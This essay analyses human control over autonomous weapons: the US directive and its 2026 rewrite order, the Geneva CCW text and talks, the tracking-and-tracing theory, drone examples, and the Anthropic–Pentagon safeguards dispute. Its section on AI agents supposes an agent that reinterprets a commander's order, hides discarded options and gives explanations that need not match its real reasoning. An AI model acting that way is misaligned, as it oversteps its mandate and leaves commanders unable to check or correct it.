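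Switching from human approval to a human veto matters most when the operator is busy. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, and a careful check takes two minutes. In ten minutes she can check five of the 20 targets. If the drones need her approval, they leave the other 15 alone, and some enemy vehicles escape. If the drones attack unless she objects, they strike 15 targets that nobody has checked.

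The doctrine does not order commanders to use such systems. It warns against relying too heavily on AI, and an appendix states that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. However, it predicts that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is about the present, so it does not contradict the doctrine's new chapter, which is about the future. The Pentagon also said that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", but it promised a person in the loop only for the critical ones. For the rest, being in charge could mean only supervising.

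### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision would endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give him good reason to worry about friendly forces as well as civilians.

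The deadline for the update was 3 September. Just Security treated the update as still pending in late July, and no reissued directive had been published by early December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The 2023 text is the latest known policy, but it may no longer be in force.

The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

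Some senators want to put a requirement for human judgment into law, along with some of the directive's rules on testing and reporting accidents. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that their bill does not explain what that judgment would look like. Such a law would stop a president from deleting the phrase, but he could still interpret it more loosely.

### The Geneva text

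The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft calls for such judgement and control to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with the law. It lists several measures that states should take:

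- have a person assess the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keep it within a defined area and use it only against military objects.

"Context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate". But the draft applies human judgment to what the weapon does in use, while the directive's phrase covers what the weapon's design allows. The list also gives critics something to check, because it is easier to prove that an army set no time limit than that its judgment was inappropriate.

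The final text seems weaker. Delegates who described it in September spoke of "control and human judgment", which could mean that the control need not be human. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach "human" to both words. In an automatic transcript of the next meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply judgment and control. France said the group still had to deal with limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. But the United States praised the text for explaining how control and judgment relate.

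The group also had to agree on which weapons the text covers. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, put his interpretation on the record just before the report was adopted. In his view, the test is what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is still autonomous if people choose a type of target and the weapon selects which objects of that type to attack. A "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning the attack have chosen that group themselves.

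Suppose an officer sees six tanks in a field and sends drones that divide the six among themselves. This use seems to fall outside the definition because he chose the group. If he sends the same drones to find any tank in the valley, that use falls within the definition.

The December draft also excludes a weapon from its definition if a person intervenes to select the target. The draft would therefore not affect the software that helped prepare the strike on the school at Minab, no matter how little the people who approved the target had checked.

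Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of an attack. It is reasonable not to require constant control, since nobody has that over an artillery shell either. If Türkiye is right that the phrase creates no new standard, the text mostly restates existing law.

### The decision of 21 November

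The review conference had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted talks on a binding treaty to begin in 2027. It favours banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Autonomous weapons could then target tanks, but not houses that soldiers were using.

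WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day by demanding that observers speak last. Türkiye had already said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

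Counts of the states on the other side vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. WGCU reports that at least 50 wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, though not necessarily a binding one.

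Reports differ on whether France and Germany want binding rules. WGCU lists them among the states that do, while Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays *The Guardian*, lists them among those that preferred a non-binding deal. In September France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but was ready to compromise, which may be why reporters read its position differently.

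Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, and that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

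Any one state can block the result in 2028 too. The treaty's supporters could negotiate it in another forum, as states did to ban landmines, but a treaty written without the United States and Russia would not bind them, and both are developing these weapons.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners usually ask for *meaningful human control*, a stronger phrase that needs a definition just as badly. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. They then adapted this to machines, which gave them two conditions:

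1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to steer the weapon or approve each attack, so an autonomous weapon can meet both. A weapon can also fail both even when a person fires it. The officers who reviewed names from Lavender made the final decision, but they reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name and could hardly respond to a reason for sparing someone if they had no time to find it.

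Tracking has to concern *moral* reasons, or it would be too easy to satisfy. If whoever sent the drone to the Zaporizhzhia gas station wanted to burn civilian fuel, a drone that did so would have acted as intended. People who disagree about morality or the law of war may therefore also disagree about whether a weapon is under control.

### A drone released for one hour

Suppose an officer releases a drone for one hour to attack enemy armoured vehicles along five kilometres of road. The drone has no radio link and explodes when it hits something. The table shows four possible flights.

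| Minute | What the drone finds | What the officer would want | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A tank advancing | Attack | Attacks |
| 25 | A crew leaving its tank with raised hands | Hold fire | Attacks, unless it recognises surrender |
| 40 | Refugees walking between the tanks | Wait | Attacks, unless it checks for people nearby |
| 50 | A tank, just after a ceasefire | Return | Attacks |

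The drone tracks the officer's reasons in the first flight. Better software could let it do so in the second and third, but it would need a message from outside to detect the ceasefire.

A shorter flight can help as much as better software, because the officer's decision is most likely to fit the facts soon after he makes it. If every ten minutes bring an independent 5% chance that something will happen to make the officer want to stop, the drone's risk of missing it is 5% in a ten-minute flight and 26% in an hour-long flight (1 − 0.95⁶).

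Whether responsibility can be traced to the officer depends on what he knows. If he has seen test results showing that the drone ignores raised hands, and has the authority to keep it on the ground, it is fair to hold him responsible for using it near troops who may surrender. If his superiors told him only that it hunts tanks, he knows the road but not the drone's weakness. The engineers may know about the weakness without knowing where the drone will be used. In that case, nobody understands both well enough to foresee the killing of surrendering troops, even though the army as a whole has all the information.

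The next table compares the standards on four variants. The entries are interpretations, because neither official text mentions these cases.

| Use of the drone | US directive of 2023 | December 2025 Geneva draft | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes over a road the officer has just seen | Permitted after review | Permitted | Probably met |
| One hour over 100 square kilometres, no link | Could be permitted after review | Doubtful, because of the limits on time and area | Tracking probably fails |
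| Drone may choose a new search area | Only if this fits the commander's intentions | Conflicts with the limit on changing its mission | Tracking doubtful |
| Person approves each target in 20 seconds | Permitted | Outside the definition | May fail both |

The official texts and the philosophers' account differ most in the last row. Governments mostly distinguish weapons by whether a person takes part in choosing the target, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether that person's part makes any difference.

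Their standard would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can read a drone's time limit but can't easily measure whether an officer understood it. The December draft's limits on time, area and targets are a reasonable substitute, because they make both conditions easier to meet.

### When an AI agent interprets the order

AI agents, which work towards a goal through many steps that nobody has listed for them, add a further problem. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described plans for a "network of AI agents" to give commanders information faster, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". The argument against relying on that judgment is that agents take over both the initiative and the interpretation of the order from people before anyone makes the final decision.

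Suppose a commander tells an agent to stop the enemy's supplies from reaching a town. The agent has to decide what counts as a supply route, where to search, and which facts to report. It proposes attacking six trucks, then a bridge, then a fuel depot behind a clinic. The commander approves or rejects each proposal, but she never asked whether a bridge was worth destroying, and she doesn't see the alternatives the agent discarded. She may find it hard to notice that the agent took "supplies" to include food for civilians.

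Human staff officers also interpret orders and bring their commander a short list of options. Armies encourage this because the commander can't think of everything. But she can ask a staff officer what he left out, and he can be punished for hiding a clinic from her. She could also question an agent, and it might answer more of her questions, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the proposal. Tracing is also harder with an agent, unless someone understands how it tends to interpret orders like hers.

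An agent might respond to reasons better than the drone on the road. It could withdraw its own proposal after receiving news of a ceasefire. For that to count as human control, someone still has to set the agent's purposes and notice when it has misinterpreted them. France wanted to pursue a limit on weapons changing their own missions, which is directly relevant to this requirement.

### Jamming, speed and the enemy

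The military case for autonomy is strongest where a person cannot take part. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Suppose that under jamming, piloted drones hit 20% of the time and drones that can finish the attack alone hit 60% of the time. An army that needs 60 hits must launch 300 piloted drones or 100 autonomous ones. If it has to rely on piloted drones and can't build the extra 200, it loses ground and soldiers.

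Speed causes the same problem in defence. If 50 attacking drones arrive within a minute and a person needs five seconds to approve each shot, the crew can stop at most 12. Requiring approval would protect nobody, and the other 38 drones might kill civilians.

British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. One told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." This argument has some merit, because a government has a duty to protect its own people, and if it loses to an enemy that murders prisoners, its restraint may lead to more deaths than it prevented.

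These arguments justify different kinds of autonomy. Jamming gives an army a reason to let a drone finish attacking a vehicle that the drone's pilot has already chosen. It is a weaker reason to let the drone pick a new target after losing the link to its pilot, since the drone could often return or destroy itself instead. An army can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, though the cable limits their range and can snag.

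The need for speed is a very strong argument for automating defenses against incoming missiles and drones. It is a much weaker argument for automating a planned attack on a building, as at Minab, because the attacker chooses when to strike.

Enemy conduct does not release an army from the duty to spare civilians. But a promise that a human will approve every attack goes beyond what the law clearly requires, and a government may reasonably reconsider it if keeping it leads to many deaths. The government should also ask whether the enemy gains an advantage by letting weapons attack without human approval. A weapon that misidentifies its targets may hit the forces using it, and an American special operations officer told reporters that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered."

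The Red Cross proposal would allow much of what supporters of autonomous weapons want for military reasons, including interceptors and drones that hunt tanks without a link to an operator. It would rule out autonomous attacks on infantry, which is a real disadvantage in Ukraine, where soldiers often attack on foot in small groups. Those are also the attacks in which a weapon is most likely to encounter someone who is wounded or trying to surrender.

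### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the same dispute broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon was already running Anthropic's models on its classified networks, and it later used them in operations against Iran. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

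Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The company also held that people should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could resolve the concern about reliability, but not necessarily the one about who makes the decision.

Pentagon officials said that they did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company should dictate the military's operational decisions. Their point about companies is fair, because voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but have no such power over a supplier. A commander also can't depend on software whose maker may object to a lawful mission.

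"Any lawful use" offers little reassurance about autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them. The main restriction is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own and which the president ordered it to loosen in June. Anthropic may also know better than its customer how its models fail. Like a manufacturer that refuses to certify an engine for a certain aircraft, it can refuse a use without taking control of the military, which may then buy from another supplier.

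Besides changing suppliers, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk in February and March. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The ruling is not evidence for or against Amodei's claim about reliability, since a court can allow the government to exclude a supplier without determining whether its model can recognise a surrendering crew.
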